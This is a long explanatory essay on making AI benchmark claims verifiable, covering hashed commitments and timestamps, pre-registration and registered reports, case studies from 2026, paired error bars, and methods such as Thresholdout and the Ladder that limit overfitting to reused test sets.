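Cryptographers call this a commitment. If *P* is the plan, *s* the salt and *H* the hash function, the vendor publishes *H*(*s* ‖ *P*), where ‖ means joining the two. A commitment must prevent the vendor from substituting another plan later and prevent anyone else from working out the plan from the hash. SHA-256 prevents substitution because even a vendor that prepared two plans in advance would need about 2^128 attempts, by any publicly known method on an ordinary computer, to give them the same hash.

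The salt keeps the hashed text secret. Suppose the vendor hashes only its pass mark, a whole number from 0 to 100, without a salt. A rival with a laptop can hash all 101 numbers in well under a second and see which hash matches the published one. Allowing one decimal place hardly helps, because it gives only 1,001 possibilities. Hashing the whole plan is no safer if the rival can guess the rest of it, perhaps because the vendor uses a standard form for a well-known benchmark. The rival can then fill in the form with each possible pass mark and hash every version.

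With a random 128-bit salt, the rival would have to try every pass mark with every possible salt, or about 101 × 2^128 ≈ 3 × 10^40 combinations. At a trillion guesses a second, that would take about 10^21 years. The vendor has to keep the salt, though, because without it the vendor can't prove which pass mark it registered.

The timestamp should come from a clock the researchers don't control. A date recorded by Git, a system many programmers use to store every saved version of their files, is not enough because Git takes the date from the user's own computer, and the user can set it to anything.

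PRML is one small implementation of these ideas. The user fills in nine fields in a fixed format, and the software hashes the file and gets an independent timestamp. It can also add the hash to Rekor, a public log. Anyone can then check the receipt offline. A user who wants to keep the file secret for a while should make sure it contains a salt, because nine short fields in a fixed format may be easy to guess.

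PRML's author is seeking up to $25,000 on Manifund, a site where projects ask donors for money, towards a six-month plan that costs $30,000. By late August 2026 the author had written versions of PRML in four programming languages but had no outside funding and no paying customers. The largest item in the budget, $13,000, is for linking a registered plan to evidence from the run that follows it, which PRML can't yet do in a standard way. The author claims only that the software proves someone fixed the pass mark first.

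An assurance firm told the author that its assessment plans already fix the criteria before testing, which the author calls the best objection so far. A cryptographic receipt is of little use to a client who trusts the firm, but it is more useful to a customer reading a vendor's test of its own model.

The author has also set a public test for PRML. The project will go into maintenance mode unless, by February 1, 2027, somebody requires a PRML receipt, pays for work that uses PRML, or builds PRML into an evaluation framework. The original test was stricter, because the deadline was December 1, 2026, and only adoption by a framework counted. The author disclosed the change in a dated correction, as a registered evaluator should.

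### Cheating with a valid date

Suppose Model M gets 880 of the 1,000 test questions right when the vendor runs it on Monday. The vendor registers the specimen plan on Tuesday and runs the test again on Wednesday. The timestamp is genuine and the plan predates Wednesday's run, but the vendor registered it after seeing Monday's result. Carro and colleagues call this covert "post-registration".

They think public registration discourages vendors from registering a test they have already run, because reviewers may ask for changes that are hard to make to a finished test. That works only if somebody reviews the plan and asks for changes that require a new run. Vaccaro relies on researchers to disclose earlier trials and confirm that data collection has not begun. A dishonest vendor can lie about both, but a specific written lie is riskier than silence because a former employee or a leaked log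 could expose it.

A stronger remedy is to make the earlier run impossible. An outside group could write the test questions after the vendor has registered its plan, or draw them from a pool the vendor has never seen, so the vendor can't have secretly tested the model on them. But somebody has to pay for new questions each time, and the two sides have to agree beforehand on what kind of questions to use.

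A vendor can also register many plans and reveal only one. Suppose it registers ten plans for ten different tests, and a model that doesn't deserve to pass has a 5% chance of passing each. If the results are independent, the chance of at least one false pass is

1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 0.40,

or about 40%. The vendor publishes the successful plan with its timestamp and never mentions the other nine. With twenty plans the chance is about 64%. It is lower if the tests share questions, because the results then tend to rise and fall together.

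The vendor could guarantee a pass without relying on luck by registering 101 plans for the same test, identical except for pass marks running from 0% to 100%. It would then run the test once and reveal only the plan with the highest mark that the model reached, so every model would pass.

A registry can prevent this if it lists each plan under the vendor's name and sets a date by which the vendor must disclose it. Readers would see that nine plans, or a hundred, were still undisclosed. A vendor that openly plans ten tests and wants to claim success if the model passes any of them can also correct for the number of tests. Setting the false-pass rate of each test to 0.5% returns the overall rate to about 5%. In the specimen, this would raise the pass mark from 869 to about 880.

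A public log of hashes is not enough for this, because readers may be unable to tell which entries belong to the same vendor. Even in a registry that names vendors, a vendor could register some plans through a contractor. And a registry has little effect unless customers, journals or regulators refuse claims from vendors that have not revealed their old plans.

### Two registered studies from 2026

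*Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (Zhang, 2026) tests whether language models can work out the laws of an unfamiliar world. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro read plain descriptions of events in three worlds. In the first, a steady push gives a steady speed instead of acceleration. The second follows Aristotle's physics, and in the third every measurable quantity shrinks by 1% a second. The models had to propose rules, restate them in a usable form and predict new cases. Each model made five attempts per world, for a total of 15 in each. Six attempts succeeded in the first world, six in the second and none in the third.

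Before collecting the data, Zhang put the predictions, pass criteria, prompts and judging scripts for each world into a file, wrote the file's hash in its header, and marked the version in Git. An automatic check recomputes the hash whenever someone saves a change and rejects the change if the hashes don't match. Zhang's rule for fixing a flawed plan was to create a new version and keep the old one. These locks protect well against careless or quiet edits, but less well against a determined author, who controls the repository and could replace both the file and the hash before making the repository public. An outside timestamp would have removed most of this weakness with little effort, but Zhang doesn't describe one.

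The registered rules helped when the judges disagreed. Two AI judges, a Claude model and a GPT model, assessed every answer. Zhang had registered that a human reviewer would settle their disagreements if the judges differed on more than 25% of the answers, which happened in all three worlds. In the Aristotelian world, the GPT judge agreed with the human reviewer in 14 of 17 disputed cases. In the world where a push gives a steady speed, it agreed in only 2 of 12. A researcher who was free to pick one judge afterwards could have greatly influenced the results.

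Registration also kept a wrong prediction on record. Zhang expected models in the shrinking world to fail most often by inventing a hidden quantity such as energy, but only one of the eight failures to find the rules happened this way.

The two scores of 6 out of 15 come from a later round with a different prompt. In the first round, GPT-5.5 found correct rules in the steady-speed world but failed every time on how well it organized them. Zhang then added a paragraph asking for the smallest possible set of rules, with links between them, and the scores rose in both worlds. Zhang reports the change and gives each round its own registered version. But the models faced the same two worlds again, so Zhang in effect tuned the prompt on the test. A new world, held back until the prompt was final, would have given a cleaner result.

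*Pre-registered tests of solid-state-physics-inspired LLM compression* (Lu, 2026) examines five ideas from physics for compressing language models. An AI research agent did the computing under Lu's direction. Lu dropped one idea because other researchers had already published the method, and tested the other four against registered predictions. Three failed, and the fourth gave mixed results.

Lu predicted that attention would fade exponentially with distance in 65% to 85% of the attention heads (the components of a language model that relate each word to earlier ones) in a small model, GPT-2-medium. It did so in 2 of 384. Lu also predicted that ignoring distant words would worsen the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, by no more than 2%. It worsened by 96%. Lu had registered 5% as the point at which to abandon the idea, so the failure was hard to dispute. Lu reports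 that 17 of the wider program's 18 concluded studies were negative, so a paper about only the remaining one would have given a very different impression of the program.

The plans contained mistakes. Two called for a million tokens of text from a dataset that held only about 250,000, and one named a model, Qwen3-7B, that doesn't exist. Lu logged the substitutions as deviations. A more serious error was in one experiment's data, where an average of 84% of the positions Lu analysed held padding (filler) instead of text. A correlation of 0.52, which had passed its registered threshold of 0.40, fell to 0.05 when Lu excluded the padding. The registration kept Lu from moving the threshold but couldn't reveal the bug. The main negative result still held after the correction.

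The project also had a safeguard, a script that was supposed to block the production or publication of a paper unless a registration file predated the results. When Lu checked the project's settings in September 2026, none of them activated the script. Lu found no evidence that they ever had, but does not claim that the script never ran, because some of the settings files have no recorded history and the script keeps no log. Lu also tested a detector that was meant to find numerical claims in papers. It missed all of the many claims in Lu's manuscript and read "50K tokens" as a temperature of 50 kelvin. Lu concluded that switching on the safeguard as written would have been worse than having none, because people would have trusted a check that let everything through.

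The evidence that Lu's predictions came first is therefore the dates in Git. The first two experiments ran between about 21:40 and 21:55 on May 14, 2026, and their registration files have the same date in their names. An outside timestamp would let a stranger confirm Lu's statement that the files were in the repository well before the runs.

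## Registered reports: peer review before the results exist

Two of Lu's registered plans called for more text than the dataset held, and one named a model that doesn't exist. A reviewer who reads the plan before the experiment might catch mistakes like these, which a timestamp can't reveal. Registered reports include this review, and the journal decides whether to publish before anyone knows the results.

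### Two rounds of review

The brain research journal *Cortex* introduced registered reports in 2013. More than 300 journals now offer them, according to *Practical Routes to Preregistration*, a guide by Binney, Smith and colleagues for researchers who study people with brain damage.

At Stage 1, researchers submit a paper's introduction and methods before they have any results. Reviewers judge whether the question is worth asking and whether the method can answer it, and they often ask for changes. If the editor is satisfied, the journal grants in-principle acceptance, a commitment to publish the paper whatever the results, provided the researchers follow the plan. The researchers then run the study. They can make only minor changes to the plan, and only with the editor's approval.

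At Stage 2, the authors submit the whole paper. Reviewers check whether they followed the plan, explained any deviations and discussed the results sensibly. The authors may add analyses they hadn't planned, but can't base their main conclusions on them. A dull or disappointing result is no reason to reject the paper, and Binney and colleagues say that papers are almost never rejected at this stage.

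Stage 1 reviewers may well want a bigger study. *Cortex* requires a 90% chance of detecting the predicted effect if it exists, at a significance threshold of 0.02. Suppose reviewers held Model M's vendor to that standard. The vendor wants to show that the model's accuracy is above 85%, and expects the true figure to be 88%. The number of questions it needs is

[(2.054 × √(0.85 × 0.15) + 1.282 × √(0.88 × 0.12)) / 0.03]² ≈ 1,470,

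where 2.054 and 1.282 are the numbers of standard errors that correspond to a 2% false-pass rate and a 90% chance of passing. The specimen registration had 1,000 test questions from a pool of 1,500, so the vendor would have to write more.

Reviewers can also object to the claim. If the questions used to test Model M contained only the easy numbers found in a no-calculator exam, a reviewer could make the vendor narrow its claim.

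Few if any journals require editors or reviewers to compare a paper with its ordinary pre-registration, and often nobody does. In *Study Preregistration and Avoiding the Methods Fetish/Demonization Trap* on PLOS Blogs, Hilda Bastian describes how Claesen and colleagues checked the first 27 studies to earn a pre-registration badge from the journal *Psychological Science*. Only 3 had kept to their plans or disclosed every deviation. Fourteen included analyses that weren't in the plan, and only 3 of those disclosed this. Some deviations were trivial, but a reader who relied on the badge couldn't have told which ones.

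The biggest difference is in what happens to negative results. About 98% of antidepressant trials with positive results get published, compared with 48% of those with negative results, according to *Implementing open science and reproducible research practices in mental health research*. A plan in a repository doesn't close that gap by itself, since authors can keep a plan private for up to four years at the Open Science Framework and indefinitely at AsPredicted. In-principle acceptance gives them somewhere to publish a negative result and removes most of the reason to hunt for a positive one. But it binds only the journal, so authors who dislike their results can still decide not to submit the second half of the paper.

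### Evidence from psychology, medicine and ecology

The best-known comparison of registered reports with ordinary papers is *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021). It covered the 71 registered reports that psychologists had published by November 2018 and a random sample of 152 ordinary papers that tested hypotheses. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports.

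The 96% is suspicious even without the comparison. If a share *t* of the hypotheses are true, and studies have power *w* (the chance of detecting a true effect) and a false-positive rate *α*, the expected share of positive results is

*t* × *w* + (1 − *t*) × *α*.

With 80% power, the share of positive results can't exceed 80% even if every hypothesis is true. To reach 96% without any selection, psychologists would have to test almost only true hypotheses, with far more power than most of their studies have. By contrast, at the standard *Cortex* sets, only about 48% of the hypotheses would have to be true to produce the 44%.

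The format may not have caused the whole difference. Researchers choose whether to write a registered report, and they may do so to test hypotheses they doubt or repeat a disputed experiment. Careful researchers may also be more likely to choose the format, and they might report fewer false positives in any format. Scheel and colleagues call reduced bias only a plausible factor.

A smaller comparison from parapsychology partly avoids the problem of different hypotheses. *Registered reports: an early example and analysis* found that 8.4% of 131 hypotheses in registered reports gave significant results, compared with 28.4% of 232 in ordinary papers. If psychic powers don't exist, about 5% of tests for them should give significant results by chance at the usual threshold, however promising the hypothesis looked. The 8.4% is compatible with this, since its confidence interval runs from 4.0% to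 16.8%, but the 28.4% is not. Some of the studies tested other things, but adjusting for topic made no significant difference. The comparison doesn't rule out the possibility that careful researchers preferred registration.

Soderberg and colleagues tried to control for differences between authors by matching papers. They had 353 researchers review 29 registered reports and 57 ordinary papers on similar topics, according to *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability*. About half the pairs shared a lead author or a journal. The reviewers rated the registered reports much higher for rigour and about the same for novelty. Soderberg called the evidence preliminary in the Center for Open Science's *Initial evidence that registered reports are associated with greater research rigor*, because only a randomized trial could settle the question. Nosek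 (2022) proposed one in *Randomized Trial of Registered Reports*.

The medical evidence concerns registration without advance peer review. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on their main outcome. Of the 25 published from 2000 onwards, only 2 (8%) did. All of the later trials were registered before publication, and none of the earlier ones were.

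The clean split is striking but hard to interpret, because other things changed around 2000 along with registration. Kaplan and Irvin ruled out one rival explanation, a switch from placebos to tougher comparisons, since the share of trials using placebos barely moved (60% and 64%). They could not rule out improvements in routine care, which would leave a new drug less room to do better. The institute had also become more closely involved in designing trials. Kaplan and Irvin say their study can't establish cause.

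Their most useful finding for AI evaluation is that 12 of the 25 later trials showed a significant benefit on a cardiovascular measure that the investigators had not named as primary. If the investigators had been free to choose their main outcome afterwards, they could have reported success in 12 to 14 of the trials, or 48% to 56%, which is close to the 57% from before registration. A vendor has the same freedom if it runs twelve benchmarks and then decides which one to treat as its main result.

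Pick, Takola and colleagues reviewed the evidence in *Pre-registration and Registered Reports in Ecology and Evolutionary Biology* (2026), written for SORTEE, a society that promotes open research in those fields. They found it mixed for pre-registration alone and much clearer for registered reports. The two studies that found fewer positive results or smaller effects in registered papers did not separate pre-registered studies from registered reports. In the one study of pre-registration alone, van den Akker and colleagues found that the share of positive results differed by only about one percentage point between papers with and without it. In economics trials, Brodeur and colleagues found less sign of researchers trying analyses until one worked, but only where the plan specified the analysis in detail.

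An informal survey suggests that fewer than 1% of ecology papers in 2023 had a pre-registration, and Pick and colleagues found no studies of either practice's effects in the field. Their conclusions about ecology therefore rest on evidence from other sciences, mostly psychology. According to SIPS's *Characterizing Research on the Uptake, Impacts, and Process of Registered Reports* (2026), the evidence is limited even there, and the benefits may depend on how good the reviewing is.

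### What machine learning has tried

Bertinetto, Henriques and colleagues (2020) organized *The pre-registration experiment*, a full pilot at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, after a small trial in computer vision in 2019. They thought reviewers rewarded papers for beating the best previous score, so negative results went unpublished and other groups wasted time rediscovering them. In the pilot, authors submitted proposals without experimental results, and reviewers judged the argument and the design.

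The pilot produced PMLR's *NeurIPS 2020 Workshop on Pre-registration in Machine Learning* (2021), a volume of 23 papers with results. The subjects ranged from video generation to playing Atari games with a partly quantum algorithm. The volume includes seven of the eight proposals that authors presented as talks. The eighth, on antagonistic agents in Markov games, is missing; its authors may have abandoned the work or published it elsewhere.

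The organizers ran the workshop again in 2021 and accepted ten proposals. *Pre-registration in a nutshell* (Albanie, Henriques and colleagues, 2021) gives the timetable. Proposals were due on September 19, reviewers had about a week, and authors heard the decision on October 22. They then had until May 7, 2022 to submit results. The second review checked only that authors had made a good-faith attempt to carry out the proposed experiments, a looser test than a journal's Stage 2. At least one of the ten proposals became a published paper, *Benchmarking Real-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Thodoroff, Li and Lawrence, 2022).

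The workshops show that machine-learning researchers can write and review plans in about a month, before any results exist. But the workshops had no comparison group, so we can't tell whether the format made the findings more reliable. The authors were also mostly testing their own methods, and no product launch depended on the outcome.

In *Preregistering NLP research*, van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer (2021) found only four papers that mentioned pre-registration in the main archive of natural language processing (NLP) research, and they knew of no NLP journal that offered registered reports. They drafted questions for researchers to answer before a study, including some about error analysis, in which people read through a system's mistakes. A researcher would state which errors to expect, how to sample the outputs and how many judges would look at them. This would also help with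 performance claims, because a vendor that explains away a poor score by pointing to a few faulty test questions is doing an unplanned error analysis.

Van Miltenburg and colleagues also argue that registered reports can save energy, because training and testing large models uses a lot of it and design flaws can be caught before the run. They accept, though, that a plan doesn't improve a weak theory.

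### Gundersen's search for objections

Gundersen (2021), in *The Case Against Registered Reports*, asked why AI researchers had ignored the format. None of the 20 top-ranked AI journals offered it, although 18 encouraged authors to share code and data. Gundersen found no registered reports anywhere in AI and was apparently unaware of the NeurIPS pilot, whose results volume came out a few months later. Despite its title, the column ends by supporting registered reports in journals, though Gundersen accepts several limits on their use.

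Registered reports don't suit theoretical work, which has no experiment to register, or exploratory work, which has no hypothesis to test. Neither limit affects a performance claim, because "Model M scores above 85%" is a hypothesis that a test can disprove, and the vendor can explore on development questions before Stage 1.

Speed is a bigger problem. Gundersen thinks that when researchers have a new idea, publishing it quickly matters more than evaluating it rigorously. Van Miltenburg and colleagues reply that authors with an accepted plan can take their time without worrying that somebody else will publish first. This is only half right, because the journal guarantees them a paper but can't stop a rival from publishing sooner. Nobody else can publish the first official score for a vendor's unreleased model, but a month's delay may cost the vendor sales.

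The last two limits concern conferences, which publish most AI research. They usually meet once a year and give authors a single deadline. Gundersen worried that a conference might accept a plan and then never receive the results. The NeurIPS workshops set separate deadlines for plans and results, and published the results in a later volume. This solves the scheduling problem, but readers still can't learn why a study went unfinished.

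Gundersen also answers six arguments that AI doesn't need registered reports, with varying success. One is that most AI research is theoretical, and Gundersen replies with a survey in which 81% of papers at top conferences were experimental. Another is that the field is already rigorous. Gundersen replies that other researchers had failed to reproduce many results on recommender systems, and had found unreliable results or illusory improvements in two other areas. These cases show a problem but not that registration would have prevented it, though a Stage 1 reviewer could have insisted that authors tune the old methods as carefully as the new one.

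Gundersen's weakest reply is to the objection that registered reports solve a problem specific to psychology. The reply is that AI research takes place at the borders of computers, humans and society, so it should learn from fields that study people. That argument has little bearing on a mathematics test with no human participants. A better reason for the same conclusion is that AI tests are easy to rerun.

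Gundersen was writing about academic research, where the format is fair to authors, who accept tighter rules but get a publication even if the hypothesis fails. Bastian reports Anne Scheel's point that the format is less attractive to authors who end up with spectacular results, because they might have got into a more prestigious journal that doesn't offer registered reports. Vendors have even less reason to take part, because a published failure doesn't help their sales and they can advertise a success without a journal. They would do so only if customers or regulators trusted reviewed scores more than unreviewed ones.

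### A registered report for Model M

The process described below is hypothetical, but some of its details come from Peer Community In Registered Reports, a non-profit service that reviews plans and finished papers independently of any journal. It accepts private submissions and lets authors book reviewers before the plan is ready, to shorten review from months to days.

| Time | Step |
|---|---|
| 10 weeks before launch | The vendor sends a short summary, and the review body books three reviewers. |
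| 6 weeks | The vendor submits the full plan. The reviewers reply within a week. |
| 4 weeks | The review body accepts the revised plan and records its hash and a publication deadline. |
| 2 weeks | The vendor freezes the version it will release and runs the test. The harness copies every answer to the review body. |
| Launch | The review body publishes the plan, the score and the reviewers' comments. |

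The review body has to choose the reviewers, because the vendor would prefer lenient ones and its rivals hostile ones. For Model M it might appoint a statistician, a mathematician who can judge the questions and an engineer who can read the harness. None of them should work for the vendor or a competitor. The vendor pays the same fee whatever the outcome. The answers go straight to the review body, so the vendor can't hide a bad result by never submitting the second half of the paper.

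The reviewers sign confidentiality agreements that expire at launch. Until then the public sees only the vendor's name, the hash and the deadline, so the vendor needn't reveal the model's name or what the test covers. If the vendor cancels the launch, the plan and the score still become public at the deadline, which might be six months after acceptance. Otherwise a vendor could hide a failure by cancelling the launch and renaming the model. The four years of privacy that the Open Science Framework allows would be too long, since customers would have stopped using the model by then.

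Models often change in the last weeks before release. Before the run, the vendor can ask the editor to approve a new version, as authors do for minor changes to a method. If the vendor changes the model after the run for an unrelated reason, such as a security fix, it also tests the final version and publishes both scores, and the final version's score is the official one.

If a developer changes the model because it failed, testing the new version is a second attempt, which needs new questions and a link to the first result. With two attempts, a model that should fail has an almost 10% chance of passing at least once, up from about 5% with one attempt. Readers can allow for this only if they know about both attempts.

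Many vendors will have already run the test, because they use public benchmarks throughout development. For registered reports, Binney and colleagues describe six levels of bias control, based on how much of the data the researchers have already seen, and some journals accept studies well below the top level. In a registered evaluation report, the vendor would declare its earlier runs, and the review body would print the level beside the score.

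If a vendor updates its model every few months, a full ten-week review of each update would take up much of the time before the next one. For tests that stay the same between releases, reviewers could approve a standing plan once a year. Each new model would then need only a one-page form naming the version and the new questions, which an editor could check in a day. The plan would have to require the vendor to report every release, because otherwise the vendor could submit the form only for models it expected to pass.

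Medical researchers already publish protocols that several later papers rely on, though journals don't usually promise to publish those papers. Chris Chambers, who introduced registered reports, has acknowledged that the standard format doesn't suit research programmes that produce several papers from one plan well. A new kind of test, such as a long agent task with its own tools, would still need the full review. A vendor that couldn't wait for the review could launch with a score marked "unreviewed" and add the reviewed score later.

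## What a fixed test set lets others verify, and how repeated use weakens it

Even a reviewed score is only one team's measurement. If a university later uses its own questions to test Model N, a rival of Model M, the two models' scores will differ partly because one set of questions is harder. If the university instead uses the same 1,000 items and settings as Model M's vendor, question difficulty affects both scores alike, even if the tests are a year apart.

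### Naming the version

Test sets change because maintainers repair mistakes. Suppose Model M scores 85% on a test of 1,000 items, and the maintainers then delete 20 faulty ones. Its score rises to 86.7% (850/980) if it had failed all 20, or falls to 84.7% (830/980) if it had passed them all. Neither the model nor its answers have changed, so the corrected test needs a new name, such as version 1.1, and its own hash. The maintainers should keep version 1.0 available and list the items they changed. Anyone with a model's saved answers can re-score them if the maintainers only deleted items or corrected the answer key, but somebody has to run the model again if they reworded a question.

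A team whose copy has the published hash knows it has exactly the same file. The file should therefore include the answer key and the scoring script as well as the questions. A different hash is less informative, because the cause could be a rewritten question or just an extra blank line. If the maintainers also publish a hash for each item, two teams with slightly different copies can find the items they share and compare models on those.

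Researchers can fix a table of results in the same way. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed a leaderboard run by Artificial Analysis, which changes as new models appear. Zhu saved the page on July 6, 2026, with scores for 548 model configurations, and recorded its SHA-256 hash. Zhu predicted that allowing for release dates would reduce the share of variation due to a single general factor by at least 15 percentage points. The share fell by 14.9 points, and Zhu reported the prediction as failed. With a live leaderboard, a researcher could have downloaded the data again a week later and perhaps found a fall of 15 points. But Zhu's snapshot contains only overall scores, so nobody can use it to check which questions two models answered differently.

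### How much of a lead is luck

The standard error of a score *s* on *n* independent items is √(*s*(1 − *s*) / *n*), which gave the earlier estimate of 1.1 percentage points for Model M. Miller (2024) justifies this formula in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* by treating the items as a random draw from a much larger pool of possible questions. Suppose Model N scores 83% on 1,000 items. If the two models had answered separate sets of questions, the standard error of the difference would be about 1.64 points, and Model M's 2-point lead would be about 1.2 standard errors. Two equally good models would differ by at least that much about 22% of the time.

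But the models answered the same questions, and their results on each item might look like this:

| | Model N right | Model N wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Model M right** | 810 | 40 |
| **Model M wrong** | 20 | 130 |

The 940 items on which the models agree don't favour either one. In a paired comparison, the checker subtracts Model N's result from Model M's on every item, which gives 1 for 40 items, −1 for 20 and 0 for the rest. The standard error of the average difference is

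√((0.060 − 0.020²) / 1,000) ≈ 0.77 points,

where 0.060 is the share of items on which the models differ and 0.020 is Model M's lead. The lead is now about 2.6 standard errors, and equally good models would be that far apart only about 1% of the time.

Nobody can do this calculation from the two totals. The scores would also be 85% and 83% if Model M solved everything Model N solved and 20 more items, which would make the lead 4.5 standard errors. They would be the same again if Model M solved 170 items that Model N missed and Model N solved 150 that Model M missed, but the lead would then be only 1.1 standard errors. To let others compare models properly, a vendor has to publish the result on each item.

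*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) points out that no single error bar per model works for every comparison, because the error depends on which two models are compared. The software library *evalci* (2026) therefore takes a table of per-item results as its input instead of two scores. Its makers reanalysed a public comparison of several models and found that a third of the gaps between neighbouring ranks were not statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

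The formulas above also assume that the items are independent, which they often aren't. The mathematics test MGSM has 2,500 questions, made up of 250 problems in ten languages each, and a model that can't solve a problem in French will often fail it in German too. Using results from Anthropic's models, Miller calculated a standard error of 1.62 points on MGSM after allowing for this, compared with 0.86 from the ordinary formula. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the corrected standard error was three times the ordinary one.

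If items come in groups of *m*, and results within a group have a correlation of *r*, the standard error grows by a factor of about

√(1 + (*m* − 1)*r*).

For MGSM, a correlation of 0.28 is enough to produce the increase Miller found. Underestimated standard errors seem common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that the standard errors in typical language-model evaluations are 40% to 60% too small.

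### These questions or questions like them

A score depends partly on which items happen to be in the test and partly on chance in the model's answers, since a model may answer the same question differently when asked again. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), report AI 800-3 for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes two quantities that evaluators often confuse. Benchmark accuracy, which a re-run checks, is how well a model does on the exact items in the test. Generalized accuracy, which a re-test checks, is how well it would do on all questions of that kind.

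Suppose Model M always gets 800 of its 1,000 items right, always gets 100 wrong and has an even chance on the other 100. Its benchmark accuracy is 85%, and one run measures it with a standard error of

√(100 × 0.5 × 0.5) / 1,000 = 0.5 points.

Two runs on these items should agree within about 1.4 points 95% of the time, whereas runs on two separate sets of 1,000 items would agree only within about 3 points. A university that re-runs the test and gets 82.5% should therefore look for a difference in the settings or the model version, though chance alone could explain the same score on new questions.

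An evaluator can reduce the effect of random variation in a model's answers by asking each question several times and averaging the scores. In one of Miller's examples, where the questions range evenly from impossible to certain for the model, asking each question twice cuts the variance of the overall score by a third, and asking four times cuts it by half. Further repetition in this example can bring the total reduction close to two-thirds but no higher, because the remaining variance comes from the choice of questions. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to make the answers steadier, because this changes the model being tested and can increase the variation between questions.

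Keller and colleagues tested 22 models on three benchmarks. They recommend considering a generalized linear mixed model, a statistical method that estimates each AI model's ability and each question's difficulty. It can give narrower error bars for generalized accuracy, which is accuracy across the wider set of questions similar to those in the test, but it needs more assumptions about the data. According to NIST's *New Report*, which summarizes the work, some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy on the science test GPQA-Diamond but not in generalized accuracy. The vendor of the higher-scoring model in such a pair could truthfully claim the higher score on that test, but the result wouldn't support a claim that its model is better at such questions in general.

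The method can also reveal problems with a test. On GPQA-Diamond, the question writers' difficulty labels had little relation to which questions were hard for the models.

### What each score gives away

All these error bars assume that nobody used scores on the test to build the model. A vendor breaks that assumption if it tests a model, changes it, tests it again and keeps the changes that raised its score. This practice, which statisticians call adaptive reuse, can inflate the score more than picking the best of several finished variants, because each score gives the vendor a little information about the answers, and the vendor can combine that information over many tests.

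*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack that shows how repeated use weakens a test set. If a test has 1,000 yes-or-no questions with secret answers, an attacker who knows nothing about the subject can fill in 400 answer sheets by flipping coins and learn the score of each. The best sheet will get about 55%. The attacker then throws away the sheets that scored below 50% and, for each question, takes the majority answer among the roughly 200 that remain. These sheets average only about 51.3%, but their small advantages add up, and the combined sheet will score about 64%. On new questions, the attacker would still be guessing and would get about 50%.

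People can overfit a test set without meaning to. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) simulated an analyst with 10,000 training examples and 10,000 test examples, each with 10,000 measurements and a yes-or-no label. All the data were random, so no method could beat 50% accuracy on new examples. The analyst looked for measurements that correlated with the label in both sets and built a predictor from the 500 that looked best. On the same test examples, the predictor appeared to be more than 63% accurate. The result was misleading because the analyst had already used those examples to check the measurements, which seemed a prudent step.

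In the worst case, the error of an ordinary leaderboard grows in proportion to √(*k*/*n*) after *k* submissions on *n* test items. If the participant fixes all *k* submissions in advance, the error grows much more slowly, in proportion to √(log *k* / *n*).

This conflicts with the paired comparison, which needs results on each item. Those results reveal much more about the answers than a total does, and on a yes-or-no test, anyone with one marked answer sheet can work out the whole key. The owner of a hidden test set could give item-level results to an independent checker and publish them after retiring the questions.

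### Two ways to limit the leak

Dwork and colleagues proposed Thresholdout, a method for reusing a hidden test set, or holdout, many times. For Model M, the 500 development questions could serve as the open data and the 1,000 test questions as the holdout. Whoever runs the test compares the model's scores on the two sets. If they differ by less than a threshold, say about 4 points, the vendor gets back only its development score and learns only that the holdout score is close to it. If they differ by more, the vendor gets the holdout score with some random noise added. The test closes after a fixed number of these noisy scores have been given out. The threshold also varies slightly at random, which makes it hard to work out the holdout score by probing.

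The proof uses differential privacy, a technique for publishing statistics that barely depend on any one record, or in this case on any one item. Suppose a vendor makes *m* queries and wants every answer to be within *τ* of the truth, except with probability *β*. Apart from a slowly growing factor, the number of items it needs is proportional to

√*B* × ln(*m*/*β*) / *τ*²,

where *B* is the budget. The number of queries matters little, because it appears only inside a logarithm. What costs items is the number of times the development score turns out to be misleading.

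However, the proof's constants are so large that, with a budget of one, it covers 100 queries at a tolerance of 5 points and 95% confidence only if the test has about 5.5 million items. Dwork and colleagues say the settings in the proof are not meant for direct use. They used looser settings in their simulation, and Thresholdout still prevented the false 63%.

Blum and Hardt's Ladder is simpler and needs no open data. It works like this:

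1. The organizer chooses a step size, such as 1 percentage point.
2. A participant submits answers, and the organizer scores them privately.
3. If the score beats the participant's previous best by more than the step, the organizer rounds it to the nearest step and publishes it as the new best.
4. Otherwise, the organizer shows the previous best again.

With a step of 1 point, if Model M's published best is 85%, a new version that scores 85.6% will still show 85%, and one that scores 86.3% will show 86%. The published score can rise at most about 100 times, however many versions the vendor submits, which limits what the vendor can learn. The coin-flipping attack mostly fails because a random answer sheet soon stops beating the best one so far.

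Blum and Hardt proved that the Ladder's error is at most of the order of

(log(*kn*) / *n*)^(1/3),

and that no method can do better than √(log *k* / *n*). Hardt (2017), in *Climbing a shaky ladder*, later narrowed the gap with a randomized version whose error shrinks like 1/*n*^0.4 instead of 1/*n*^(1/3). For Model M's 1,000 items and 100 submissions, the original formula gives 23 points even before any constant, which is useless as a guarantee. But the bound grows very slowly. Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 raises it by only 12%, while the worst-case error of an ordinary leaderboard grows tenfold.

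Blum and Hardt also give a version that sets its own step size, using one standard error of the paired difference between the new submission and the previous best. For Models M and N that would be 0.77 points. When they replayed 1,785 submissions to a real photo-quality contest, this version produced almost the same ranking as the organizers had. The few changes in the top ten were too small to be statistically significant.

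The guarantee assumes that each participant has one account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of items needed to keep the error within a given limit grows in proportion to the number of accounts. A vendor that enters 27 anonymous variants, as Meta did on Chatbot Arena, could count as 27 participants, so an organizer should apply the Ladder to the vendor as a whole.

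### New images for old tests

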